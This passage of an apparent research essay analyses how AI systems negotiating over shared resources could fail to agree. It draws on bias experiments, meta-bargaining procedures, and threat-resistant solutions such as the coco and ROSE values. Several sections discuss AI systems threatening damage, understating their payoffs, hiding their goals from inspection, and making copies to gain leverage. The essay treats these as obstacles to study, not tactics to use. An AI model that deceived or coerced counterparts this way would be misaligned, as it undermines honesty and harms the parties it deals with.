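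Babcock, Loewenstein and various coauthors studied how such biases affect negotiations. In their main experiment, one person played a motorcyclist who was suing a driver for $100,000 after an accident, and another played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and knew that a judge had read it too. They had half an hour to settle, in six rounds of sealed offers. Every round without a settlement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, up to $25,000. If they never settled, the judge's award applied. It was $30,560, but they didn't know the amount. Before negotiating, they privately estimated the award and said what they considered a fair settlement. They got a reward if their estimate was accurate, which gave them a reason to be honest with themselves.

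In the early experiments, plaintiffs' estimates of the award were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. This doesn't prove that the bias makes negotiations fail, since stubborn people might be both more biased and less willing to settle. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor 2006) describes a 1995 experiment that addressed this problem. Some participants learned their role before reading the evidence, and others only after reading it and making their estimates. Those who learned their role first were more biased and settled less often, as we would expect if people read evidence selectively.

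Babcock and colleagues later tried to remove the bias with 49 pairs of business students. In 23 of the pairs, both students had to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating.

| | Ordinary instructions | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Plaintiff's estimate minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |

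Across both groups, the average gap between estimates was $6,562 for the pairs that settled and $41,800 for the ten that didn't.

Part of this effect is the mutual optimism in Fearon's model rather than a disagreement about fairness, since a plaintiff who overestimates the award also overestimates what will happen without a deal. But optimism doesn't seem to explain everything. At the start, failing to settle would cost a pair $50,000 in fees between them. The average gap among pairs that failed to settle was $41,800, so even a pair with that gap had settlements available that both should have preferred to the judge's decision. After one failed round, only $40,000 of avoidable fees remained, and such a pair no longer had a settlement that both should have preferred. Something else must have kept them from settling in the first round. They may have been holding out for what they considered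 fair, or hoping for a better offer.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment on computers. Participants again settled less often when they learned their role first, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian comparison with the original favored no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful. They found that self-serving judgments about which legal arguments mattered accounted for the whole effect. The direction of the effect seems plausible, but a drop from 35% to 4% in a sample of 49 pairs is not a reliable estimate of its size.

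*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of negotiations with more at stake, between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked each side which other districts were comparable to its own. This is much like choosing a bargaining rule, because both sides can accept that "teachers should earn what they earn in comparable districts" while disagreeing about the salary. The study linked self-serving judgments to failed negotiations, though Autor points out that the answers might have been strategic and that other factors could explain the link. The laboratory experiments in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) avoid some of these problems. In them, a failure to settle led to a strike that was costly for both sides, and the strikes lasted longer when the negotiators'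 ideas of fairness were more biased.

These judgments seem sincere. Spamann (2024) prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias", because the bias persists after people give up their role and no longer have a motive to distort their view. Sincerity makes the problem harder to solve, since a party that knows it is bluffing can stop. *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining* models people who make take-it-or-leave-it offers, and bargaining breaks down because some of them don't understand their own bias. Telling people about the bias may not be enough. In an earlier experiment, participants whom Babcock and colleagues had warned about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

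An AI system could acquire a similar bias by imitating people, or because its developers rewarded it for getting good terms for its client. If so, its mismatches with other systems would mostly be clashes, because each system would sincerely favor the rule that suited its own side. Developers could check for this bias with the method of the 1995 experiment. They could give copies of a system the same dispute, tell some which side they represent before they read the evidence and others afterwards, and compare which deals the two groups call fair.

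## Can parties with different solutions still agree?

If A demands 6.86 at the compute site and B demands 4, at least one of them has to give way or both get nothing. But neither has to change its mind about what is fair. An agent can keep several rules and switch between them. It can stick to one rule but sometimes accept a deal it considers unfair. Or the two agents can submit their rules to a procedure that uses both to choose a deal.

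### Switching between rules

The norm-adaptive policies that Stastny and colleagues tested can switch between *norms*, each of which consists of a way of behaving, a test for violations and a punishment for them. One of these policies, amTFT(*W*), is a version of the researchers' tit-for-tat algorithm that starts from a set *W* of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single one. It also needs to know the other agent's rewards. It works like this:

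1. Pick a welfare function from the set, at random or in order of preference, and act on it.
2. If the other agent seems to be following a different welfare function, pick again from the set.
3. If the other agent is really defecting, punish it as the original algorithm would.

Each agent checks whether the other is using a different welfare function before punishing it, so it no longer mistakes an honest disagreement for cheating. The check also helps the agents coordinate in the concert game, where the fixed versions kept going to different concerts. If both agents accept both welfare functions and each picks again at random after every mismatch, they have a one-in-two chance of meeting at each attempt.

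In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents had no acceptable solution in common. In one pairing in the bargaining Coin Game, a utilitarian agent and an inequity-averse agent scored only 0.12 when each accepted only its own function. The score rose to 0.69 when the inequity-averse agent also accepted the utilitarian function, and to 0.91 when the utilitarian agent also accepted the inequity-averse function or when both agents accepted both. When the agents' functions were swapped, they scored 0.92 with each accepting only its own, and making one agent flexible changed the score to 0.95 or 0.85, depending on which agent it was.

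These sets had at most two members. If two agents each had ten functions and shared only one, random picks would both land on the shared function about once in a hundred attempts. Stastny and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent with a large set should favor the functions its counterpart is most likely to use.

However, other agents can exploit this flexibility. An agent that accepts either welfare function will follow the inequity-averse one if that is all its opponent will accept. Suppose that at the compute site, A prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, B prefers the Nash solution, and each can be flexible or rigid. If two flexible systems are equally likely to use either rule, the average payoffs are as follows.

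| | B: Nash only | B: either rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Kalai-Smorodinsky only** | 0, 0 | 6.86, 3.43 |
| **A: either rule** | 6, 4 | 6.43, 3.71 |

Each party does best to be rigid if the other is flexible, and flexible if the other is rigid. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Stastny and colleagues note that adding functions to a favorite one makes neither side worse off, but this is true only against some opponents. In the table, A gains 6 by becoming flexible if B is rigid, but loses 0.43 if B is already flexible.

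Less obvious forms of rigidity have the same effect. Two agents that accept every reasonable rule in principle, but each pick their own favorite most of the time, will take longer to agree. An agent that tries to guess and accommodate its opponent's rule can be exploited by agents that don't. Stastny and colleagues argue that no cleverer algorithm can remove this trade-off, because there is a limit to how well mismatched agents can do while remaining unexploitable.

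An agent also has to recognize which rule the other side is following. That was feasible in the experiments because people had chosen the welfare functions in advance. In a real dispute, a greedy system could claim that whichever reasonable rule favored it was its sincere view of fairness. And if two systems follow the same rule but disagree about the facts, switching rules won't help. Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents might instead deliberate together about the axioms behind each solution.

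### Accepting unfair deals some of the time

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to cooperate while being harder to exploit. In his example, two agents that can read each other's source code play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 8 in total if both always defect and 12 if both always cooperate. One agent might offer to cooperate in only three rounds if the other cooperates in all four, which would give it 14 and the other 9. Although 9 is better than 8, an agent that accepts will keep getting this offer, because its opponents can see from its code that it will accept.

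Suppose the opponent sincerely thinks a fair deal gives it 13 and the agent 11. Accepting that deal would still give opponents a reason to adopt convenient ideas of fairness. But the agent can safely accept a deal that gives the opponent 11 and itself 10. The opponent would have got 12 by agreeing to the agent's idea of fairness, so it gains nothing by insisting on its own. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair deal only if both sides do worse than they would under a fair one.

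He suggests that each agent prepare a list of deals, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later deal gives both sides less, and the agent itself loses more than the other side. With the agent's own payoff first, the list might be (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). Two agents with slightly different ideas of fairness should find a deal where their lists meet. If the lists don't meet, the agents get the outcome they would have had without cooperating.

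A commenter on the post achieved the same effect with probabilities. The agent could accept the 13-to-11 deal with 80% probability and otherwise defect. The opponent's expected payoff is then 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as from the fair deal. If the agent accepts with a slightly lower probability, the opponent loses a little by asking for more.

This version is easy to apply to the compute site. Suppose that A proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal, (6.86, 3.43), and B considers the Nash deal, (6, 4), fair. B should accept with a probability just below

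(A's gain from the fair deal) / (A's gain from the deal it proposes) = 6 / 6.86 = 7/8.

A then expects just under 6, so it would have done slightly better by proposing to share. B expects just under 3 (7/8 × 3.43). If both had followed the Nash solution, A would have got almost the same and B would have got 1 more. If both had followed the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A would have got 0.86 more and B 0.43 more. But if B had refused, both would have got 0.

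The more A demands, the less often B accepts.

| Deal A proposes | B accepts with probability just under | A expects just under | B expects just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6.86, 3.43) | 87.5% | 6 | 3 |
| (8, 2.67) | 75% | 6 | 2 |
| (9, 2) | 67% | 6 | 1.33 |

B doesn't need a common unit of utility to do this, since the formula only compares two of A's gains. It does need to know A's payoffs, including what A would get without a deal. Yudkowsky also warns that the agent must take the other side's alternatives into account. For instance, if A could repeat its offer once after a refusal, B would accept at least one of the two offers with probability 63/64. A would then expect 6.75, so it would benefit from asking for more.

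B also has to refuse when the random draw requires it, even though accepting would be worth 3.43 and refusing is worth nothing. A has to believe that B will do this, or A might hold out, expecting B to give in. A one-in-eight chance of failure is tolerable if the site just sits idle, but not if failure means war. Safe Pareto improvements, changes to the bargaining that leave no party worse off whatever its original strategy, might make these failures less harmful.

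If both sides use the rule, both lose more. If B proposes sharing, A considers the offer unfair and accepts with probability just under 6/7, so A expects 5.14 and B expects 3.43. If a fair coin decides who proposes, A expects about 5.57 and B about 3.21.

Another commenter, Stuart, proposed a simpler rule that is better for both and needs no dice. Each party gets the share that the other considers fair for it. At the compute site, A gets 6, because B thinks that is fair for A, and B gets 3.43, because A thinks that is fair for B. This is the most that two unexploitable systems with these rules can get.

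But Stuart's rule gives the parties no reason to make reasonable claims. A's payoff depends only on what B considers fair, so A loses nothing by claiming that it deserves all 12. If even a few opponents would give in to such a claim, A has a reason to make it. If B claims sole use for the same reason, each system assigns the other nothing, and both get 0. Yudkowsky therefore wanted unfair demands to lower the payoff of the party making them. A third commenter noted that even a tiny penalty would deter an opponent that would otherwise lose nothing by hurting the agent, and suggested that highly intelligent agents that could read each other's code might reduce the penalty almost to zero.

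Another proposal from the discussion is to give whatever the two parties leave unclaimed to a third party, so that it isn't wasted. But one of the two could bribe the third party to hand it over, which would again reward unfair demands.

All these versions take each party's idea of fairness as given. Yudkowsky openly assumes a "magical" solution that identifies the fair deal, because utilities have no common unit. One commenter proposed using the Nash product, calling it the only reasonable choice that doesn't depend on units, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't depend on them either. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later post that formalizes Yudkowsky's idea, also takes as given each player's "fair set", the outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

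### Shrinking the set of deals

Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, turns the choice of a bargaining solution into a game, an approach economists call *meta-bargaining*. Each party proposes a solution, and the procedure applies both to the set of feasible deals. Each party demands what its own solution would give it. If the demands are incompatible, the procedure removes every deal that would give either party more than it demanded, then repeats these steps with the remaining deals.

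Here is what happens at the compute site if A submits Kalai-Smorodinsky and B submits Nash.

| Round | Most A can get | Most B can get | A demands | B demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 6.86 | 4 |
| 2 | 6.86 | 4 | 6.40 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 4 | 6.19 | 4 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 4 | 6.10 | 4 |

In the second round, for example, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of 6.86 and 4. That fraction is 93%, so A gets 6.40. The distance between A's demand and 6 roughly halves with each round, so the process converges on (6, 4), the Nash deal. The systems wouldn't need to play endless rounds, because they could calculate the end point once they knew each other's rules.

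B never has to lower its demand because the Nash solution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Each round removes deals that give A more than its last demand or B more than 4. The Nash deal survives every round, so it remains the Nash solution of the remaining deals. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, however, depends on the most each party could get. The first round lowers B's maximum from 6 to 4 and A's from 12 to 6.86, a proportionally larger cut, and every later round lowers only A's maximum.

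If B submits Nash, A gets 6 either way, so it can't do better than to submit Nash too. If both submit Kalai-Smorodinsky, B gets 3.43 and could raise this to 4 by switching to Nash. So at this site it is an equilibrium for both to submit Nash, but not for both to submit Kalai-Smorodinsky. Van Damme proves that only the Nash solution is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem. Other solutions can be equilibria in particular problems, such as symmetric ones where all the permitted solutions pick the same deal.

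The theorem applies only if every solution the parties submit satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, invariance to rescaling and *risk sensitivity*, which means that a party never loses when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. This excludes the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions, which are not invariant to rescaling.

This restriction is important. Suppose that A submits Nash and B submits the egalitarian solution. A demands 6 and B demands 4.5, so the procedure removes all deals worth more than 6 to A or more than 4.5 to B. The Nash deal (6, 4) and the egalitarian deal (4.5, 4.5) both remain. Since both solutions satisfy independence, the demands stay the same in every later round and the systems never reach a deal.

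The egalitarian solution would also beat Kalai-Smorodinsky. If A submits Kalai-Smorodinsky and B submits egalitarian, A's demands fall from 6.86 to 6.05, then to 5.57, and eventually approach 4.5. The procedure favors any solution that doesn't depend on the removed deals, because removing deals only weakens solutions that do. Nash therefore wins partly because the theorem excludes its strongest competitors. That exclusion makes sense for systems with no common unit of utility, but it is harder to justify when both systems care about money and sincerely believe in equal profits.

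*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* also shows that a much weaker axiom, which van Damme calls recursivity, can replace independence. So someone who rejects independence as a principle of fairness may still have to accept the Nash solution.

### Other procedures

Naeve-Steinweg (1999) objected that van Damme's procedure is not always Pareto optimal. For example, if A submits Nash and B submits Kalai-Smorodinsky, A demands 6 and B demands 3.43. These demands are compatible, so A and B get exactly what they demanded and waste the rest. Removing the deals above those demands doesn't help, because that removes all the better deals. Naeve-Steinweg's modified procedure leads to the same conclusions as van Damme's and has additional desirable properties.

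Another fix would be a procedure that lets the parties submit any bargaining solution. Trockel (2002) presents one in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*. It allows the solutions that van Damme excludes, and Trockel proves a result in favor of the Nash solution for any number of players. This answers the objection that the Nash solution is selected only because its competitors are excluded. But the parties still have to accept Trockel's procedure instead of someone else's.

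The systems could instead improve the disagreement point. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) analyzes the Minimal Agreement Procedure, which raises this point at each stage until it approaches the Pareto frontier. At the compute site, both Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky give A at least 6 and B at least 3.43. The systems could treat (6, 3.43) as already agreed and bargain over what remains. The remaining part of the frontier is a straight line, and both solutions pick its midpoint, (6.43, 3.71). The systems would agree in the second round and waste nothing.

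However, this version gives the parties more reason to exaggerate. If B submitted the egalitarian solution instead of Nash, the systems would start from (4.5, 3.43), and applying both solutions again would guarantee B at least 4.05. B would therefore gain by falsely claiming to believe in equality. Under van Damme's procedure, the same claim would risk a stalemate if A had submitted Nash.

Theorists can also design procedures that favor solutions other than Nash. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* repairs undesirable properties in procedures by van Damme and Chun. It then modifies Chun's procedure in another way, so that only the egalitarian solution is an equilibrium in every game. Other procedures support the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012), however, describes a procedure that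 leads to the Nash solution when the parties start with a dual pair of egalitarian criteria. So a system that wanted a particular bargaining solution could often get it by arguing for the right procedure.

### Disagreement about the repair

The choice of a repair can be another bargaining problem. Suppose again that A follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and B follows Nash.

| Repair | A expects | B expects |
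|---|---|---|
| Both accept either rule | 6.43 | 3.71 |
| A proposes and B sometimes refuses | just under 6 | just under 3 |
| B proposes and A sometimes refuses | just under 5.14 | just under 3.43 |
| Each gets what the other considers fair | 6 | 3.43 |
| Shrink the feasible set | 6 | 4 |
| Raise the disagreement point | 6.43 | 3.71 |

Both systems can agree to reject the wasteful repairs if an efficient one is available. But A would rather raise the disagreement point and B would rather shrink the feasible set, so if each insists on its favorite procedure, they still have no deal.

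They could apply their original rules to this new dispute, allowing lotteries between the two procedures. Using the Nash solution, B would choose to shrink the feasible set for certain, while A, using the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, would choose a roughly even lottery between the procedures, worth about (6.21, 3.86). So the systems would disagree again and would need a further procedure to settle the new disagreement.

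Stastny and colleagues allow for such a hierarchy in their definition of *higher-order* norms, which govern how agents switch between ordinary norms. Agents can have different higher-order norms too. Two systems might both be willing to compromise, but one might think the system with the stronger fallback should decide how, while the other prefers to toss a coin. Adding another level helps only if the parties are more likely to agree at that level.

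There is some reason to think the differences would shrink at each step. For A, the difference is 0.86 between the two original solutions, 0.43 between the two efficient procedures, and 0.21 between the two ways of choosing a procedure. Eventually, a system would have very little to lose by giving way. But both systems would still lose everything if they failed to agree, and each might expect the other to concede because the difference was so small. The experiment in which people coordinated worse over $5 and $5.10 than over larger differences suggests that even small conflicts of interest can prevent coordination.

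Some repairs need less agreement than others. B can decide by itself how often to accept unfair offers, as long as A knows it will. A flexible system can also adapt to a rigid one on its own, provided that it accepts the rigid system's rule. Van Damme's procedure and its variants work only if both parties take part and keep to the result.

To adopt a joint procedure, developers would have to agree on one in advance, and they could use the same negotiations to agree on a bargaining solution directly. The procedure's one advantage is that each developer could keep the rule it considers fair. That might make the procedure easier to accept, at least for developers who hadn't yet calculated which rule the procedure would favor.

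## What must the parties share besides the formula?

Suppose A and B have both agreed to use the Nash solution, and A then finds a way to damage some of B's other hardware. If the talks break down, A can now make B lose 3. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (0, −3), so the Nash solution maximizes

*x*<sub>A</sub> × (*x*<sub>B</sub> + 3).

Sharing the compute site scores 6 × 7 = 42. A lottery with a 62.5% chance of sharing and a 37.5% chance of sole use by A scores 8.25 × 5.5, or about 45.4. No other deal scores higher, so the solution is the lottery, which raises A's expected payoff from 6 to 8.25 and lowers B's from 4 to 2.5.

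B might refuse to count the threat. It would then calculate from (0, 0) as before and demand 4, while A demands 8.25. B can get at most 2.5 when A gets 8.25, so they reach no deal, even though both applied the same formula to the same site without error. If A carries out its threat, the result is (0, −3), which is worse than an ordinary clash.

To apply the Nash solution, the systems need to know what each would get from every possible deal and from no deal. Those payoffs depend on forecasts. Someone also has to decide who counts as a party. Two systems can announce the same rule and still disagree about any of these inputs.

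### Threats and the disagreement point

The systems could disagree about the fallback even if neither makes threats. For example, B might think it could find another site, while A doubts it. Small differences don't always matter, because the Nash solution is still to share if B's fallback is worth anything from 0 to 2. But if it is worth 3, the deal becomes (4.5, 4.5). If B believes in this fallback and A doesn't, B would demand 4.5 and A would demand 6, and both would get nothing.

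Threats are a bigger problem because a party can create them on purpose. Under the Nash solution, each unit of harm A can threaten raises A's payoff by 0.75, until A has the whole site. Changing the rule doesn't remove the incentive. The same threat of 3 raises A's payoff from 6.86 to 7.76 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and from 4.5 to 6.6 under the egalitarian one. The threat doesn't change the utilitarian solution, but that solution already gave A the site.

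Nash built threats into his theory in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In his threat game, each party first chooses what it will do if the talks fail. The two choices determine the disagreement point, and the parties then apply the Nash solution from that point. In equilibrium, neither can get a better deal by choosing a different threat. Each party therefore chooses a threat for its effect on the deal, and may choose one it would hate to carry out.

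If threats set the disagreement point, the threatened party can end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) studies agents that can't communicate and have to guess which compromise the others will choose. In one of his examples, a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the players (4, 4) and mutual defection gives them (3, 3). The second player also has a move that leaves the first with −3 or −4 and the second with 2. In the threat game, the disagreement point is (−3, 2). The Nash solution then gives the second player 4.75 and the first 2.5, which is less than the 3 the first would have got from mutual defection.

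Treutlein objects that using such a disagreement point assumes parties can commit to threats they would not want to carry out, and that it seems reasonable for a rational agent to refuse to give in to coercion. But he notes that the line between extortion and fair trade depends on what we take as the default. Suppose A has been cooling B's hardware for free, and B would lose 3 if A stopped. A could reasonably describe stopping as the end of a favor, while B could reasonably describe it as a threat, and the two descriptions lead to different Nash deals.

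### Attempts to make threats worthless

Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai introduced the *coco value*, short for "cooperative-competitive value", in 2013 as a rule for two parties who can pay each other. It splits each outcome's payoffs, *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub>, into two parts. In the cooperative part, both parties get (*u*<sub>A</sub> + *u*<sub>B</sub>)/2, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, A gets (*u*<sub>A</sub> − *u*<sub>B</sub>)/2 and B gets the negative of that, so they are in a zero-sum game. Each party's coco value is the highest payoff available in the cooperative part plus what that party would get if both played the competitive part optimally.

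If the payoffs at the compute site were amounts of money, the largest total would be 12, so the cooperative part would give each system 6. Either system could block a deal, so the competitive part would be worth 0 and the coco value would be (6, 6). If A could also make B lose 3, the competitive part would be worth 1.5 to A and −1.5 to B, and the coco value would be (7.5, 4.5).

A therefore gains half the value of the damage it could do, without doing any. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor objects to this in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If you invent something that another party would pay $1,000 to avoid, the coco value lets you collect $500 for not using it, so everyone has a reason to keep inventing worse things.

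Kalai and Kalai proved that the coco value is the only rule that satisfies a certain list of axioms, so any other rule must violate at least one of them. Diffractor would give up the axiom that a party never does worse by having more options. In the game of chicken, a driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If someone installs a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that the driver swerve sometimes. Nash's threat game rests on a similar axiom, that restricting a party's strategies can't make it better off.

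Diffractor's post suggests using an equilibrium as the fallback, so that each party's behavior after a breakdown is its best response to the other's. If damaging B's hardware would leave A even slightly worse off, A won't do it once talks have failed, so the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the systems share the site. However, a game can have many equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose one. Small changes in preferences can also change the result abruptly. If A got even 0.01 of satisfaction from the damage, A would carry out the threat, the disagreement point would reflect all of the damage, and A's payoff would jump to about 8.25. One commenter noted that an equilibrium fallback gives agents a reason to change their preferences before they bargain, and in this example slight spite would greatly increase A's payoff.

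Diffractor later proposed the *ROSE value* (2022), which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". Imagine that A moves first and that B then does whatever is best for itself, unless A pays it to do something else. The most A can extract is

*S*<sub>A</sub> = the maximum, over A's moves, of (the largest total B could then produce − the most B could then get for itself).

*S*<sub>B</sub> is the same quantity when B moves first. If *M* is the largest total the two could produce together, A's ROSE value is (*M* + *S*<sub>A</sub> − *S*<sub>B</sub>)/2 and B gets the rest. This is the average of what A would get by going first and by going second. If A can add 3 units of harm to any of its moves, the harm lowers the total and B's best payoff by the same amount, so *S*<sub>A</sub> doesn't change and A gains nothing.

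The formula assumes that the parties can pay each other. Diffractor extends it to cases where they can't by finding deals where the two parties make equal concessions. Each party's concession is the gap between its payoff and the most it could get without the other walking away. We compare the concessions using the rate at which the parties can trade payoffs along the frontier at that deal.

The compute site has two such deals:

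| Deal | A gives up | B gives up | Value to B of one unit of A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | 12 − 6 = 6 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 1/3 |
| (7.5, 3) | 12 − 7.5 = 4.5 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 2/3 |

Neither deal changes if A threatens to lower B's breakdown payoff to −3. The most A can demand is still the whole site, as it was when the breakdown payoffs were (0, 0).

But A will prefer (7.5, 3) and B will prefer (6, 4), so they have another bargaining problem. Diffractor suggests more rounds of bargaining, each starting from a better fallback than the last, but has not proved that this works.

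The protection against threats is also incomplete. In the site example, it relies on B having nothing else to give. If B could pay A out of its own funds, the threat would raise A's maximum demand from 12 to 15, because B would give up the site and almost 3 more to avoid losing 3. The deal would then move from (6, 6) to (7.5, 4.5), as it does under the coco value. Diffractor acknowledges that threats can still work when the harm depends on what the victim does, and calls the ROSE value threat-resistant rather than threat-proof.

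Ignoring threats can also deprive people of bargaining power that most of us would consider legitimate. Suppose a baker has spent $1 on ingredients and has a loaf that will go in the bin if it isn't sold. The baker gains nothing by binning it, so the ROSE value treats a refusal to sell as an empty threat and gives the baker about a cent. To cover the cost, the baker would have to agree on a price before baking.

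### Misreported payoffs

Each system also has to learn the other's payoffs, and each can gain by lying about its own. Suppose A claims that sharing is worth only 5 to it instead of 6. The Nash solution calculated from this false number gives A a one-in-seven chance of sole use and otherwise has the systems share. The true expected payoffs are then about 6.86 for A and 3.43 for B. This is exactly the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal, so A can get the result of its preferred rule by understating one number while appearing to follow B's preferred rule.

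B can gain at this site by lying about its fallback, though not by lying about how much it likes sharing. If A believes that B has an alternative worth 3, B gets 4.5 instead of 4. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) discusses two parties who want to build a machine that will serve them both, and lists this incentive to lie among the problems a practical method would have to solve.

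A cleverer procedure can't always make honesty free. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a well-known result about a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an item, where either valuation could turn out to be the higher one. They showed that no procedure can do all of the following:

- ensure a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does
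- make honesty the best policy for both parties
- leave neither party worse off for taking part
- work without money from outside

For example, suppose A is selling B some computing time, and each one's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only if B values the time at least $25 more than A does. They get about 84% of the gains they could have made if they had known each other's valuations.

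AI systems might escape this result by inspecting each other's goals. If A could read B's utility function, B couldn't mislead A about it. But a trained neural network usually doesn't contain a utility function that anyone can look up, and systems may get better at hiding their goals as quickly as others get better at detecting them. Inspection would also come too late if a system had already changed its goals to get a better deal, because a system that has really come to value sharing at 5 is telling the truth when it says so.

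### Different forecasts

Even honest systems that know each other's goals can expect different outcomes from the same deal. Suppose A expects sharing to yield (6, 4), while B thinks the two workloads would slow each other down and yield only (3, 2). B then expects both systems to do better by tossing a coin for sole use, which yields (6, 3). If each system applies the Nash solution to its own forecast, A proposes sharing and B proposes the coin toss.

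Critch shows that an efficient agreement has to evaluate each party's payoff using that party's own beliefs. Sharing then counts as 6 for A and 2 for B, so the Nash solution is the coin toss. A still thinks B would be happier sharing, but that belief doesn't affect the calculation.

Parties with different beliefs can also gain by betting with each other. In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal split.

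To achieve this, the robot has to multiply the weight it puts on each party's expected utility by the probability that the party had given to what the robot observed. No robot with fixed weights can do it. If the weights start equal and the cake looks red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, and the robot gives Alice the cake. Over time, an efficient robot gives more and more priority to whichever party has predicted its observations better.

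This result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. That is unrealistic if Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, because she should want to learn from him before betting. Critch suggests that she might offer him more control over the machine in exchange for the information. A shared bargaining rule also doesn't ensure that the parties report their beliefs honestly, or that whoever loses the bet lets the robot give the cake away.

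### Scales and weights

Parties who want to maximize a sum of utilities need comparable units. One proposal is to rescale their payoffs so that each party's payoffs vary equally across the possible outcomes. At the compute site, this means multiplying B's payoffs by about 1.9, and sharing then gives the largest total.

Treutlein argues against choosing a compromise this way, because it can leave a party worse off than with no compromise. In his example, two players each have two options:

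| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither compromises | 0 | 0 |
| Only player 1 compromises | −1 | 3 |
| Only player 2 compromises | −3 | −1 |
| Both compromise | −4 | 2 |

The two players' payoffs already vary equally, so their scales need no adjustment relative to each other. The total payoff is highest, at 2, when only player 1 compromises, but player 1 would do better to refuse. The method also requires the players to agree on which outcomes to include and how much weight to give each. Treutlein treats all four outcomes as equally likely, and a different assumption could change the scales.

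Weights matter most when the parties have to act separately. Treutlein considers agents who each maximize a weighted sum of everyone's utilities in their own part of the world. If each agent can trade one party's utility for another's in small steps, they must all use the same weights to reach an efficient outcome. If two agents used different weights, they would trade A's utility for B's at different rates, so one could shift toward A and the other toward B in a way that left both A and B better off. Treutlein recommends deriving the weights from a bargaining solution and thinks the Nash solution could be a focal point.

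### Three or more parties

If two parties can't agree, there is no deal, but with three parties, two can still make a deal without the third. The Nash solution for all three maximizes the product of their gains, yet a pair may still prefer a deal of its own.

In one of Treutlein's examples, each of three parties gets 3 if they all act alone. The first two can do a lot for each other and for the third, but the third can do little for them. The Nash solution gives the first two about 4.33 each and the third about 5.67, so the party that contributes least gains the most. The first two can guarantee themselves 5 each by leaving together. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also favors the third party. A deal that gave the first two 5 each and the third 3 would be stable, but neither rule selects it.

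In another example, three parties would get (5, 5, 15) by acting alone, and no deal is stable if that is the disagreement point. The first two can get 8 each by cooperating, but this cuts the third's payoff to 5. The third won't accept less than 15 and the first two won't accept less than 8 each, but no deal gives all three that much. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using an equilibrium as the disagreement point, which Diffractor's post had suggested for two parties. Treutlein proves that a stable outcome exists under a more pessimistic assumption about what those left out of a deal will do, provided that each party's utility is a simple sum of what the others do for it. So the parties have to agree on how those left out would respond before they can judge a deal.

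The coco value also becomes harder to use with more than two parties. Shiran Rachmilevitch showed in 2019 that its axioms then cannot all hold together with a mild condition about parties that make no difference to the game.

AI systems raise a further difficulty because they can copy themselves. If A and B divide 12 units of money and either can block the deal, the Nash solution gives each 6. If A instead enters as two copies and each copy can block the deal, each of the three parties gets 4, so A's side gets 8. B will want to count the copies as one party. But if two systems began as copies and have since developed different goals, A might object to B counting them as one.

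### The hardest input to share

The systems don't need a common scale if they choose the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and developers can agree in advance on how to count copies. Payoffs and forecasts are harder to agree on, but they are facts about the systems, so better ways to inspect the systems would help.

The disagreement point is the hardest thing to share. One commenter on Diffractor's post proposed that it should reflect what actually happens when bargaining breaks down, but noted that nobody observes this if the parties always reach a deal. Threats make it harder still, because more information doesn't settle whether to count them. Even if A could prove that it would carry out a threat to damage B's hardware, B could reasonably refuse to give in, since giving in would encourage more threats. *Surrogate goals*, which draw threats away from what an agent cares about, could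 limit the damage.

Developers who want their systems to share the Nash solution must therefore also specify a fallback. For instance, they could tell their systems to calculate every deal as if neither side could harm the other. The systems would still need a shared definition of harm that covers cases such as A switching off the free cooling.

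## Can the cost of failure be cut without agreement on fairness?

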